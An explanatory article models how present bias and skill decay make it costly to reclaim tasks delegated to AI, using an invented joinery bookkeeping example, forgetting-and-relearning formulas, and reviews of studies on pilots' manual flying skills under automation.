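# Rising costs of reclaiming control from AI as skills and knowledge decay

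## What does it mean to reclaim a task from an AI, and why might people put it off?

Delegating a task to an AI means letting it do something that a person or an organisation used to do. Reclaiming the task means taking it back, so that people do it, or at least could do it, without the AI. There is seldom a formal obstacle, since whoever delegated the task can cancel a subscription or change an instruction at any time. But reclaiming takes effort, which people tend to put off. Economists have modelled this kind of postponement with simple algebra since the early 1990s, at first for tasks such as sending parcels and writing term papers, and the same models fit the AI case with little change.

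In an invented example, a joinery with eight employees lets an AI keep its books. The AI records invoices, matches them to bank payments and prepares the tax return. The owner used to do all this on Friday afternoons, and the AI makes fewer mistakes than she did. But it bothers her that when the bank asks why margins fell in the spring, she has to pass the question to the AI and cannot tell whether its answer is good.

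She intends to take the books back. She estimates that the one-time effort, or reclaiming cost, c, would be about 20 hours, spent relearning the software, working out how the AI has rearranged the accounts, setting up a weekly routine and fixing the first month's mistakes. In return she would gain a weekly benefit of control, v, worth about one hour of her time after subtracting the time she spends on the books. Taking them back is worthwhile, because the gains continue indefinitely and make up for the 20 hours within five months. But she has to put in the 20 hours in the week she acts, while the gains start a week later and arrive gradually.

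### Present bias

In *Doing It Now or Later*, a 1999 article on which much of the later work builds, O'Donoghue and Rabin use the term "immediate costs" for activities like this, where the effort comes before the benefit. Their examples include writing a paper and mowing the lawn. If people are asked in February whether they would rather do seven hours of unpleasant work on April 1 or eight hours on April 15, virtually everyone picks the seven hours. Given the same choice on the morning of April 1, most will be tempted to wait until April 15, even though only the nearness of the first date has changed.

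Economists call this tendency present bias. The usual formula for it comes from Phelps and Pollak, who devised it in 1968 to describe how much one generation cares about the next; David Laibson applied it in the 1990s to the successive selves of a single person. Write uₜ for how well off a person is in period t. In period t she then judges her prospects by

Uₜ = uₜ + β(δuₜ₊₁ + δ²uₜ₊₂ + δ³uₜ₊₃ + …)

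The discount factor δ represents ordinary patience. It measures how much a gain is worth compared with the same gain one period earlier, and it is the same for any two neighbouring periods. The present bias β is a number below 1 that multiplies the value of everything in the future equally, whether it is a week or a year away. Setting β = 1 removes the bias and gives the unbiased planner, whose choices are the standard for what would have been best.

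Ordinary impatience can't explain why an owner would repeatedly and sincerely promise herself to reclaim her books from an AI and then put it off. Explaining that requires present bias, which β represents. Crawford (2014) points out in *Now or Later?* that if a person without present bias finds something worth doing next week, she finds it even more worth doing now, other things equal. So if reclaiming the books is equally hard every week, an unbiased owner who leaves them with the AI this week has decided that reclaiming them isn't worthwhile, and she won't promise herself to do it next Friday.

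*Present Bias* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2015), a look back over twenty years of research, stresses that the bias concerns when people feel effort or enjoyment, not when money changes hands. It cites an experiment by Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger that compared effort and money directly and found present bias only for effort. This is a reason to measure the burden of reclaiming a task in hours. The owner of a firm could pay a consultant's invoice next month, but she has to do the relearning herself, on a particular afternoon.

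### Naive and sophisticated people

Someone with present bias will also have it next week, and her behavior depends partly on whether she knows this. O'Donoghue and Rabin describe two extremes, and suspect that real people have something of both. A naive person believes she won't have this bias in future, so she expects to carry out whatever plan looks best to her today. A sophisticated person correctly predicts her future bias and plans around it. The two types have the same preferences and differ only in what they expect of themselves.

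Their main example shows how much the two can differ. Someone must write a report on one of the next four Saturdays and will miss that day's film. The films get better each week, so the cost of missing one is 3, then 5, 8 and 13. The reward for the report is the same whenever she writes it, and β is one half.

The unbiased planner writes the report on the first Saturday and misses a film worth 3. The naive person compares 3 today with half of 5, which is 2.5, and waits. A week later she compares 5 with half of 8 and waits again, and on the third Saturday she waits because 8 is more than half of 13. She writes the report on the last Saturday and misses the best film. The sophisticated person reasons backwards. She sees that she would also wait on the third Saturday, so if she skips the second she will end up missing the film worth 13. Half of 13 is more than 5, so she will write the report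 on the second Saturday. Knowing this, she sees the first film and finishes the report one week after the unbiased planner and two weeks before the naive person.

A deadline rescues the naive person here, because on the fourth Saturday she has no choice. The joinery has no such date.

### Akerlof's parcel

In *Procrastination and Obedience* (Akerlof, 1991), the economist George Akerlof describes putting off a chore that had no firm deadline. While he was living in India for a year, his friend Joseph Stiglitz visited and left behind a box of clothes for him to send on. Akerlof expected posting it to take a full working day, and every morning for more than eight months he decided to send it the next morning. A few months before he left India, he finally put the box in the shipment of another friend who was moving home.

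His explanation was that whatever he would otherwise do that day seemed pressing, while the activities of later days seemed vague, and so he overrated the cost of sending the box today by a constant factor. Kleinberg and Oren (2014), in *Time-Inconsistent Planning*, turn this into a condition for delay. Let c be the cost of sending the box and v the value of one day's use of the clothes, and leave out ordinary discounting (δ = 1). Today's cost looms larger than tomorrow's by the factor 1/β, so the sender waits whenever

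(1/β − 1)c > v

The left side is the relief he feels at moving the chore out of today, and the right side is the loss from one day's delay. If posting the box takes eight hours and β is 0.7, the left side comes to about 3.4 hours, and he will wait unless one day's use of some old clothes is worth that much. Since neither side changes overnight, he faces the same comparison the next morning.

*Akerlof on Procrastination* (2025), a post on the blog Socioproctology that ridicules Akerlof's lecture, objects that the delay was sensible, because sea mail from India was slow and unreliable and an acquaintance with room in a suitcase would eventually fly to America. The objection has some merit, and the owner of the joinery might likewise have good reason to wait for software that makes the handover easier. But by his own account, Akerlof planned some two hundred times to go to the post office the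 next day, whereas someone waiting for a traveller would have planned to wait.

His story also had a natural end. Once he was about to leave, getting the clothes to Stiglitz a little sooner was no longer worth a day's work, so it made sense to send the box with a friend. A firm that has delegated its bookkeeping to an AI cannot expect a similar chance to take it back without effort.

### The bookkeeping case in numbers

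For chores with no deadline at all the closest model is O'Donoghue and Rabin (2000), in *Choice and Procrastination*. A person can act in any period, pays c once, and receives v in every period afterwards. The joinery fits this exactly if the cost stays at 20 hours however long the owner waits. (In practice it tends to rise as skills and routines fade, which makes the waiting more expensive.)

Let a period be a week, with v = 1 hour, β = 0.7 and δ = 0.99. The whole stream of future gains is then worth V = δv/(1 − δ) = 99 hours to an unbiased planner at the moment of reclaiming. To the owner, acting now is worth

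βV − c = 0.7 × 99 − 20 = 49.3 hours

because the gains lie in the future and shrink by β while the effort counts in full. Acting next week is worth

βδ(V − c) = 0.7 × 0.99 × 79 = 54.7 hours

because by then both the gains and the effort lie in the future, and β shrinks them alike. Next week wins by more than five hours. When next week comes it has become "now", the sums are the same, and the week after wins by the same margin.

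| When the owner reclaims the books | Value to her today (β = 0.7) | Value to the unbiased planner (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| This week | 49.3 | 79.0 |
| Next week | 54.7 | 78.2 |
| In twelve weeks | 49.0 | 70.0 |
| Never | 0 | 0 |

The naive owner never reclaims the books, although she would much rather do it today than never. This differs from finding a chore too much trouble. In an exercise example that Crawford uses, the effort is 6, the later benefit is 8 and β is one half, so exercising today is worth less than nothing (4 − 6) and only exercising tomorrow appeals. For the joinery's owner, reclaiming the books is clearly worth the effort each week, but waiting until the next week always seems slightly better.

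By the planner's reckoning, the owner loses about 47 minutes by delaying a week, 32 hours by delaying a year, and all 79 hours by never acting. This fits Akerlof's account of small errors that accumulate. One can question whether the planner's view is the right one, and O'Donoghue and Rabin concede that economists have no agreed standard of welfare for people whose preferences shift in this way. The choice of standard hardly matters here, because the owner in week one prefers acting at once to never acting, and if she does act, every later version of her gets the gains without having done the work.

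The sophisticated owner does better because she knows she will be just as reluctant next week. She works out when she would actually do the job if she waited. Waiting is better than acting now if the delay would be eleven weeks or fewer, but the table shows that acting now is better if it would be twelve or more. She therefore never waits longer than eleven weeks when the cost is constant.

Rearranging the comparison between this week and next shows that the owner waits whenever (1 − βδ)c > βδv, which here means 6.1 hours of relief against 0.7 hours of lost benefit. V does not appear in this condition. O'Donoghue and Rabin observe that whether a naive person ever does a task depends on its immediate cost and the benefit lost through a brief delay, and has very little to do with the long-run benefit. With these values of β and δ, the owner will put off any chore that takes more than about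 2.3 hours for each weekly hour gained.

The value of δ matters little. A weekly δ of 0.99 is too low to be realistic, because it compounds to 0.59 over a year. O'Donoghue and Rabin's retrospective gives 0.59 as an example of implausible impatience when it applies between any two years. With δ = 0.999, the stream of gains is worth ten times as much, but waiting until next week is still worth more than starting now, by 684.6 hours to 679.3. β doesn't have to be as low as 0.7 either, since any β below about 0.96 produces endless delay in the weekly version.

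How long "now" lasts matters more. According to the retrospective, thirty daily decisions, each slightly biased, will look like extreme impatience in monthly data, so a value of β means little without the period it applies to. Crawford suggests that two thirds is plausible for a single day. If the joinery's owner reconsiders every morning and loses only a seventh of an hour by waiting another day, even β = 0.99 is enough to leave the AI doing the books for good.

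Another result in the 2000 paper suggests that the option of a full return to manual books can keep an owner from taking even a smaller step. Suppose a naive owner could spend one hour learning to check a sample of the AI's entries and gain half an hour a week. If this were her only option, she would do it at once, since doing it today is worth 33.7 hours to her and doing it next week is worth 33.6. If she could also make the full return, she would do neither. She would expect to make the full return next week, which is worth 54.7 hours to her, so the small step would look like wasted effort. O'Donoghue and Rabin conclude that adding an attractive option can make someone procrastinate who would otherwise have acted, and that people may put off important goals more than trivial ones.

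### An assistant that does as it is told

None of this requires the AI to misbehave. Suppose the joinery's system is perfectly obedient and would hand over the books on the day the owner asked for them. Every Friday she tells it "not yet, next week", and means it. If the system follows each of these instructions, it keeps the books for good, an outcome she never chose and would have turned down had anyone offered it to her. *Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, describes a similarly gradual danger for whole societies. It argues that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state through many small replacements of human work and judgement, with no sudden takeover and no AI system seeking power. This could happen in part because institutions that no longer need people's participation have less reason to serve them. The pressure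 in this account comes largely from competition, as firms and governments that keep humans involved fall behind those that do not. Present bias does not depend on competition, so the owner would keep postponing the task even if hers were the only joinery in the county.

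## Why does taking a task back cost more the longer one waits?

The joinery calculations fixed the reclaiming cost at 20 hours, but in practice the cost depends on when the owner acts. Let cₜ be the cost of reclaiming in period t, and let g, the cost growth rate, be the fraction by which that cost rises with each period of delay.

The owner's 20 hours have four parts. She has to relearn bookkeeping, because she has stopped doing it. She has to recover know-how and records, such as why one customer's deposits sit in a separate account. She has to rebuild a routine, with a fixed afternoon for the books and someone to bring her the delivery notes. The hours also include the output she loses until she is back in practice, because her books will be later and worse than the AI's.

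Delay affects these parts differently. Skill starts to fade as soon as practice stops, whereas know-how can survive for years and then be lost on the day one employee leaves. The division into four parts is a convenience, not a finding. Of the four, relearning is the one that psychologists have studied for more than a century and the one that follows a simple mathematical law.

### A law of forgetting and relearning

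Let s be a person's skill at doing the task unaided, from 0 for none to 1 for full skill. Lambiotte (2026), in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, assumes that it changes as follows:

ds/dt = −λ_A s while the AI does the task

ds/dt = λ_H (1 − s) while the person does it

While the AI does the task, a person loses a fixed share of her remaining skill per unit of time, at the rate λ_A. When she works by hand, she regains a fixed share of the skill she is missing, at the rate λ_H. If λ_A is 0.02 a week, she loses about 2% of her remaining skill each week, and half of it is gone after 35 weeks. If λ_H is 0.1 a week, she closes about a tenth of the gap to full skill with each week of practice.

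Lambiotte uses the law to study a population whose members copy their more successful peers, and describes lost skill as a switching cost that people face when they stop using AI, which grows the longer they have used it. Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, use the same kind of law, with one common rate for learning and forgetting, to study how much a manager should have a worker rely on AI. Both papers assume the law, so neither is evidence that skill behaves this way. Lambiotte chose it for its simplicity.

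### How long relearning takes

Suppose the owner starts again with skill s and wants to get back to a target s*. Her missing skill is 1 − s. After t weeks of practice it has shrunk to (1 − s)e^(−λ_H t), and she has reached the target when this equals 1 − s*. Solving for t gives the relearning time:

t = ln((1 − s)/(1 − s*)) / λ_H

The target has to lie below 1, because under this law practice brings a person ever closer to full skill without quite getting her there. Take s* = 0.9, and let her begin with full skill, so that after T weeks of delegating she has s = e^(−λ_A T) left. With λ_A = 0.02 and λ_H = 0.1 the formula gives these figures:

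| Weeks since she delegated the books | Skill left | Weeks of relearning | Relearning added by one more week's delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 0.77 | 8.3 | 4.5 days |
| 26 | 0.59 | 14.0 | 2 days |
| 52 | 0.35 | 18.7 | 0.8 days |
| 104 | 0.12 | 21.7 | 0.2 days |
| No limit | 0 | 23.0 | 0 |

She needs no relearning for the first five weeks, because her skill is still above 0.9. The next week of delay adds more than a week and a half of relearning. By the end of the first year, another week of delay adds less than a day.

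Relearning time levels off at 23 weeks because someone who has forgotten everything needs only as long as a complete beginner to reach the same target. If she forgets faster, she approaches this limit sooner, but the limit stays the same. With λ_A at 0.04, she would need 14 weeks of relearning after 13 weeks away instead of after 26. A more demanding target does raise the limit. A task that is safe only at s* = 0.99 takes up to 46 weeks to relearn, twice the limit for a task where 0.9 is enough.

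### Does real skill fade like this?

The closest thing to a direct check on the forgetting rate is *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a meta-analysis in *Psychological Bulletin* that pools 1,344 results from 457 reports on skills with a physical component. Without regular use, people lost half of their training gains after about 6.5 months when the test measured accuracy, 13 months when it measured speed, and 11 months when it measured both. A forgetting rate of 0.02 a week means a half-life of eight months, which falls within that range.

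The shape of the decline fits an exponential curve less well. Tatel's 2023 dissertation, *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, found that skill fell in a roughly straight line over the first two years. On tests of accuracy, the gains from training were all gone after about 15 months. If the decline were exponential and half the gains were lost by 6.5 months, a fifth would remain at 15 months. Curved lines fitted the accuracy data somewhat better than a straight one, but Tatel rejected them because they showed skill rising again at some intervals. The dissertation also draws on 457 sources, so it hardly counts as separate evidence. Its long-run data are thin, since only 14 of the 493 intervals between training and test were longer than a year and nearly half were shorter than a week.

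The shape of the skill's decline changes relearning time only modestly. If the owner's skill falls in a straight line and reaches one half after 6.5 months, the formula gives about 8, 15 and 22 weeks of relearning after 13, 26 and 52 weeks, instead of 8, 14 and 19. Relearning time still rises fast and then flattens below the same limit, which comes from the part of the law that describes learning.

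Bookkeeping, though, is mostly mental work, as are many of the tasks that people now give to AI. *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998), the standard source on how physical and mental skills decay differently, pooled 178 results from studies in which people learned a task, stopped practising and were tested again. Performance fell by 0.75 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's scores ordinarily differ) on physical tasks and by 1.15 on cognitive ones. Accuracy fell by 1.00 and speed by only 0.32, so someone who returns to a task may be quick again before she is reliable.

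They left out studies in which people mentally rehearsed the task during the gap, and they cite earlier work in which such rehearsal helped more with cognitive tasks than with physical ones. An owner who reads through the AI's entries and thinks about them may therefore forget more slowly than these figures suggest, but only glancing at the monthly total does not help in this way.

The same data offer little support for any particular curve. Arthur and colleagues had hoped to fit a forgetting curve but gave up because the data were too skewed. The average loss was 1.01 standard deviations within a week, 0.65 between one and three months, 1.39 between three and six months, and 1.27 after more than a year. (The abstract gives the last figure as 1.4, but the results table gives 1.27, from three data points.) A loss of 1.27 puts the average person at about the tenth percentile of the group's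 earlier scores. It is not the share of skill lost, although Arthur and colleagues at one point read such a figure as a percentage of earlier performance.

Those averages don't trace one person's decline, because each comes from different studies with different tasks. The large loss in the first week shrank when Tatel repeated the analysis with physical skills only, from 1.01 to 0.13 on accuracy. Tatel attributes the difference to material in the older collection, such as memorised nonsense syllables, that people forget quickly. If people forgot office work as they forget nonsense syllables, most of the relearning would become necessary within weeks, and someone who had already waited a month would lose little more by waiting a year.

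That seems unlikely for a task somebody has done for years. About 88% of the data in Arthur and colleagues' analysis came from laboratories, where participants typically learned something new and practised it until they met some criterion. Earlier reviews had identified practice beyond the point of mastery as the most important protection against forgetting. Arthur and colleagues found only a weak effect, but few of their studies reported such practice, and the amount varied little among those that did. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, a meta-analysis of training relevant to workplaces, found a much smaller average loss of 0.38 and no clear linear relation between the loss and the length of disuse.

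Research on skill retention supports the direction of the law and, for physical skills, a forgetting rate of roughly the size assumed here. It does not settle the rate for an experienced bookkeeper or programmer, and it offers even less evidence for the value of λ_H, where 0.1 is just a round number. The people studied also had no machine doing the task for them in the meantime, unlike pilots flying on autopilot.

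### Relearning is faster than learning

The law treats an expert who has fallen to 0.35 exactly like a beginner who has reached 0.35. Some of the field's oldest experiments suggest that this is too pessimistic about the expert. In 1906 Swift reported that he had taught himself to type over 50 days, stopped for a little more than two years, and then retrained for 11 days. Hill practised typing daily for five months and tested himself again after 25 years and after 50, when he was over 80. Swift also trained two people to juggle and brought one of them back after six years. According to Tatel's summary, people in these studies usually came back worse than they had left off but needed far fewer trials to regain their old level than to reach it the first time.

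These were tiny studies of typing and juggling, often with the experimenter as the only subject. Still, they fit the common experience of getting back on a bicycle, which Tatel considers an example of quick relearning, not perfect retention. The rider wobbles at first, which hardly matters on a bicycle, but the first minute may be critical when someone has to resuscitate a patient.

The law changes if returning experts learn faster than beginners, or if some skill never fades. If experts relearn twice as fast, all the relearning times halve, and the limit drops to less than 12 weeks. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) allows unused skill to drift towards a default level that need not be zero. If the owner's skill never fell below 0.4, she would need at most 18 weeks to return to 0.9. Either way, the person who once did the task is the quickest to retrain.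 If she has retired and her successor has only ever worked with the AI, the successor starts near zero and learns at a beginner's pace.

A little practice during the gap also helps. Tatel found that people who had occasional chances to perform, such as an earlier test, kept more of their accuracy. The law implies the same. If the owner does the books by hand one week in four, her skill settles a little above 0.6, and relearning never takes her more than about 14 weeks.

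### What disappears all at once

Know-how and records become harder to recover in jumps rather than gradually. Keeping the joinery's books in order depends largely on tacit knowledge, which people pass on through practice and have never fully written down. The office assistant knows which supplier tends to invoice twice and which customer pays only after a phone call. While she works there, the owner can recover this knowledge in a few conversations, whether the AI has kept the books for three months or three years. Once the assistant leaves, the owner has to reconstruct it from old invoices and her own mistakes, and she won't get all of it back.

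The old accounting program is a similar case. While the licence runs, the owner can open the program and see how she used to do things. Once the joinery cancels the licence or the vendor shuts the program down, she has to move years of records into something new. Between such events, this part of taking the work back gets harder gradually, as the AI adds entries in its own way and the old records go out of date.

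These jumps can also raise the cost of relearning. The limit on that cost assumes that she can learn as easily as she did the first time. With nobody left to answer questions, λ_H may fall, and if it halves, the limit doubles to 46 weeks. An unfamiliar system may have a similar effect. The largest difference that Arthur and colleagues found was between people tested later under the conditions in which they had trained, who lost 0.94 standard deviations, and people tested later under different conditions, who lost 2.07. The second figure is based on only four data points, so it is only a hint.

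Routines should behave more like skill. In the first months, people still remember who checked what and on which day. Later, other work fills the afternoon and nobody remembers. After that, creating a new routine takes about the same effort however long the old one has been gone, at least in a firm of eight.

### Output lost during the change

While the owner relearns, her work falls short of full skill by 1 − s each week. Her total shortfall by the time she reaches the target is (s* − s)/λ_H weeks of full output, where s is her skill when she starts relearning. This is 1.3 weeks if she starts after 13 weeks, 5.5 if she starts after a year, and never more than 9 however long she waits.

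The four parts can be added together using invented figures. Suppose each week of relearning takes the owner one extra hour, a full week's bookkeeping is worth three hours of her time, and she needs 5 hours to recover know-how and records and 3 to set up a routine. If she acts after 13 weeks, relearning takes about 8 hours and lost output comes to 4. Adding the 8 hours for know-how, records and routine gives the 20 hours she estimated. The total rises to 43 hours after a year and 53 after two, even if those last 8 hours stay the same.

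The growth rate g is therefore not constant. It averages about 3.4% a week between weeks 13 and 26, 1.2% over the following half-year and 0.4% in the second year. If the assistant leaves in week 60 and recovering what she knew takes 20 hours instead of 5, the cost jumps by a third that week. A constant g can describe one stretch of this path, but over several years it would overstate the smooth growth and miss the jumps.

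The calculations so far set the AI's output, b, at 1, equal to that of a person with full skill. If b rises to 1.2, the owner gives up another fifth of a week's output in every week of relearning, which adds about 5 hours to the cost of taking the task back after 13 weeks and 11 hours after a year. A better AI would raise the cost even if she had forgotten nothing. If she needed two weeks to move the records and nobody did any bookkeeping in that time, she would lose 6 hours of output with the old AI and 7.2 with the better one. Likewise, in Lambiotte's model, working by hand yields s and working with AI yields b, so every improvement in the AI raises what even a full expert gives up by leaving it. Huang and Vishnoi find that a more capable AI also widens the range of starting points from which people end up with little skill.

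Unlike lost skill, this part of the cost has no natural limit, since the AI can go on improving. It also continues after the owner takes the books back. Every week she does without the extra fifth, worth 0.6 hours, so her benefit of control v drops from 1 hour a week to 0.4. Once b passes about 1.33, v falls below zero. An unbiased planner would then leave the books with the AI, and an owner who does the same is no longer procrastinating.

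## Do pilots who rely on automation lose the ability to fly by hand?

Airline pilots have left most of their flying to automation for decades, so they are a good group to study for skill loss. Unlike the joinery's owner, they never hand over the whole task. They still take off and usually land by hand, and they watch the instruments in between. They also can't choose when to take the task back. If the autopilot fails, the pilot has to take over within seconds, so any lost skill leads to errors instead of hours of relearning.

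### Sixteen pilots in a 747 simulator

The best-known experiment on the subject, reported in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014), put 16 volunteers in a NASA flight simulator for about five hours each. All were active Boeing 747-400 pilots. They averaged 17,844 flight hours, nearly three quarters of them in aircraft navigated by a flight management computer. A copilot working with the researchers carried out tasks on request but offered no advice.

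The researchers first varied how much help the pilots had with steering. In the fully automated condition, the autopilot flew the route. In another, the pilots moved the controls themselves but followed a flight director, a display that shows which way to steer. In the hardest, they steered using only the basic instruments. All 16 had learned to fly this way early in their careers, but only two said they still practised it at least sometimes.

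Their steering held up well all the same. During the arrival, pilots on basic instruments left their assigned course once in 48 chances. They missed 7 of 48 assigned speeds by more than 10 knots and 5 of 48 assigned altitudes by more than 300 feet, against 4 and 1 with the autopilot, and the differences were not statistically significant. On the final approach the few who strayed noticed quickly and broke off the landing. The exception was the climb after an abandoned approach, where pilots missed 12 of 32 speeds in one hand-flown condition and 2 of 32 in the other. (In the paper's table the higher number appears to belong to flying without the flight director, but the text gives it to flying with one.)

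The pilots did worse when they had to keep track of the flight themselves. The researchers took away the flight management computer and its map, and had them navigate by radio beacons, an older method that all of them had learned and none still practised. Fifteen of the 16 tuned the beacon correctly and fifteen found their way to it, so they had not forgotten how to use the equipment. But later, four never set the final approach course printed on their chart, and seven were miles off in judging where to give up the approach. Three descended below the lowest permitted altitude, and six flew the wrong heading afterwards. Four failed to start a descent to an altitude they had just read aloud. Only one pilot made none of these errors.

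The researchers then secretly switched off the system that warns of instrument failures and introduced three faults.

| Fault | Noticed something wrong | Checked other instruments | Found the cause | What happened to the flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagging | 16 of 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 strayed from their altitude |
| Heading indicator off | 15 of 16 | 10 | 9 | 6 strayed from their heading |
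| All airspeed readings false | 16 of 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 set off the stall warning |

Almost all the pilots noticed that something was wrong, but they had trouble working out what to do about it. Eight of the 16 set off the stall warning no more than twice before they had the airspeed problem under control, while the other eight set it off between 4 and 13 times. Pilots who said they sometimes practised puzzling instrument readings in their airline's refresher training did no better on any of the three faults. If disuse alone explained the errors, recent practice should have helped. Casner and colleagues suggest that the training may cover only a few familiar failures.

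### Attention while the machine flies

About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight or something else. They were thinking about something else 20% of the time under full automation and 7% of the time on basic instruments. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56), and their stall warnings sounded more often during the airspeed fault (0.76). Casner and colleagues found no such link for steering.

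They read this as a sign that pilots keep their mental skills if they closely follow what the automation is doing, and lose them if they don't. In Inside Science's *How Cockpit Computers Prejudice Pilots' Performance* (2014), Casner compared steering to tying shoes or riding a bike, which people do without thinking once they have learned how, whereas navigating requires them to stop and think. The pattern fits the larger losses on mental tasks that Arthur and colleagues found.

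But the data don't support so strong a conclusion. With 16 pilots, a correlation of 0.56 is compatible with a true value anywhere between about 0.1 and 0.8. The researchers also measured attention and errors on the same day, so a pilot who daydreams easily might have missed a turn in the simulator for that reason, without having lost any skill over the years. They had no earlier scores for these pilots and no comparison group that still flew by radio beacon, so they had to infer decline from poor performance on a task. John Hansman, an aviation researcher at MIT who took no part in the work, told Inside Science that 16 pilots is a reasonable number, given what realistic simulator studies cost.

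### 126 pilots on the same approach

A larger German study, *Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016), compared short-haul and long-haul pilots at one European airline. It tested 126 pilots, whom the airline's rostering department picked at random. About half flew short-haul routes in the Airbus A320 and landed often. The others flew long-haul routes in the larger A340, where a pilot may land only two or three times a month.

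| Group | Pilots | Own landings in past 30 days | Years since flight school |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-haul first officers | 39 | 16.1 | 5.8 |
| Short-haul captains | 30 | 16.6 | 18.1 |
| Long-haul first officers | 28 | 2.4 | 12.2 |
| Long-haul captains | 29 | 3.5 | 24.4 |

Each pilot flew a ten-minute simulator approach to Munich in gusty wind, light rain and low cloud. Eight minutes before touchdown, the autopilot and flight director failed, and the pilot had to follow the instrument landing system by hand. This system marks the correct path to the runway with radio beams, and a cockpit display shows how far the aircraft is from that path, in units called dots. In a licensing test, pilots must stay within one dot.

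Haslbeck and Hoermann found that a pilot's fleet was the best predictor of accuracy, and that long-haul pilots flew less accurately than short-haul pilots. Rank had only a small effect. Recent practice mattered much more than time since flight school or total hours flown. The study needed four groups to separate the effects of recent practice and time since training. If time since training were the main factor, the short-haul captains should have flown worse than the long-haul first officers, who had left flight school six years later.

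*Stirring the Pot* (Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar, 2018), a later analysis of the same flights, measures the size of the gap. Between 1,000 and 270 feet, the most demanding part, short-haul pilots were typically about 0.15 of a dot off the path and long-haul pilots about 0.3. Part of this difference might be a matter of style, because long-haul pilots more often left small errors uncorrected. But among pilots who kept correcting, those on the long-haul fleet were still about twice as far off.

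An average of 0.3 of a dot is well inside the limit, but some pilots went beyond it. In a related 2014 experiment, reported in *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues had 57 pilots fly a longer scenario that ended with a similar approach by hand. Seven of 27 long-haul captains went outside the licensing limits at some point, compared with 2 of 30 short-haul first officers. Some pilots may have taken part in both experiments, so the second result adds detail more than independent support. The captains were also 20 years older on average, and their last two simulator sessions had dealt more with executive decisions, whereas the first officers had practised flying by hand.

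The four-group design accounts for age and rank, but neither experiment separates the effect of practice from that of the aircraft. Every pilot with few landings flew the A340, which is more than four times as heavy as the A320 and less agile. The researchers argue that Airbus designed the two to handle alike and that the same limits apply to both, but they concede that pilots may not be able to fly them identically by hand. Comparing A340 pilots who had landed often with those who had landed seldom would help.

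### Do the two findings conflict?

Casner and colleagues concluded that steering skills were mostly intact, while Haslbeck and Hoermann concluded that they erode. The difference comes largely from how they measured errors. Casner and colleagues counted a course error only when the needle reached the end of its scale. Haslbeck and Hoermann averaged every small deviation, so they could detect a loss of precision that the other team would have missed. Casner and colleagues themselves described the pilots' steering as somewhat rusty.

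The studies also used different comparisons. The 747 pilots were compared with the autopilot and with themselves under other conditions, whereas the long-haul Airbus pilots were compared with colleagues who landed five times as often. Casner's pilots were volunteers, while Haslbeck and Kirchner's group used pilots assigned by the airline because, they argue, rather skilled pilots tend to volunteer for such tests. So the 747 results may make pilots look slightly more skilled than they are.

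The two studies don't conflict on mental skills, because the Munich approach didn't require pilots to navigate by beacon or diagnose faults. Together, the experiments suggest that pilots who seldom fly by hand steer acceptably but less precisely. They also suggest, based on 16 people, that these pilots have more trouble keeping track of the flight and sorting out failures.

### Earlier studies

The difference in how well pilots retain steering and thinking skills predates the modern cockpit. In 1971 Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to proficiency, kept them from flying for four months and tested them again. According to Casner and colleagues, pilots who had thoroughly learned to steer by instruments retained that skill well, but the pilots lost a good deal of their memory for procedures and their ability to picture where the aircraft was. Casner and colleagues see the same lesson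 in American rules, which let someone who flies by sight without passengers go almost two years without flying, but someone who flies by instruments alone only six months.

This study followed people over time, so it is more direct evidence of forgetting than any comparison of fleets. But its pilots had stopped flying altogether, while airline pilots spend several hundred hours a year in the cockpit. Pilots who watch the automation fly might forget more slowly than pilots who don't fly at all, though they might not if they aren't paying attention.

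Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues report that Ebbatson found in 2009 that working pilots' hand-flying in the preceding weeks mattered more to their performance than their total career hours. They also cite a 1995 experiment by Veillette in which pilots used to automated cockpits strayed further from the ideal path than pilots used to older ones.

Pilots may not notice that they have lost skill. The Flight Safety Foundation, a non-profit, describes a study in which 30 airline pilots flew five basic manoeuvres without automation. The pilots believed they were still highly skilled, but on average they flew every manoeuvre below the standard for an American airline pilot's licence. People who don't notice the loss will underestimate how hard it would be to take the task back, even if they have no tendency to put it off.

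### Accidents and what regulators now ask for

Concern about hand-flying comes largely from accidents such as Air France 447, Colgan Air 3407 and Asiana 214. In 2009, the autopilot on the Air France flight disconnected over the Atlantic after the airspeed readings became unreliable, and the crew stalled the aircraft. Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar cite all three accidents as cases of poor manual flying after too little recent practice.

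Accident reports are weak evidence for that claim, however. Investigators study the crews who failed, and there is no matching count of crews who took over from an autopilot and landed safely. The causes of an accident can also be hard to separate. Before a China Airlines Airbus crashed at Nagoya in 1994, the first officer accidentally selected the wrong mode while flying by hand. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the crew then engaged the autopilot and did not recognise that it was pushing the nose up. The crew's mistake was more a misunderstanding of the automation than a loss of flying skill. Leonidov (2025), in *Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills*, counts 73 losses of control in commercial jets between 2010 and 2024 and links 41 of them to manual skill. But his category includes slow recognition of the problem and wrong control inputs, which are errors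 that well-practised pilots can also make, and he grants that the effect of skill erosion is hard to isolate.

The European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA, states in *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), a bulletin to airlines and national authorities, that continuous use of automation does not help pilots maintain their manual skills and could degrade them. It encourages airlines to include hand-flying in training and, "when feasible", on ordinary flights. It also advises them to specify the conditions for hand-flying, such as weather, traffic and workload, and to monitor flight data for any loss of precision. These recommendations are not mandatory, and EASA judged that the problem did not warrant a binding directive.

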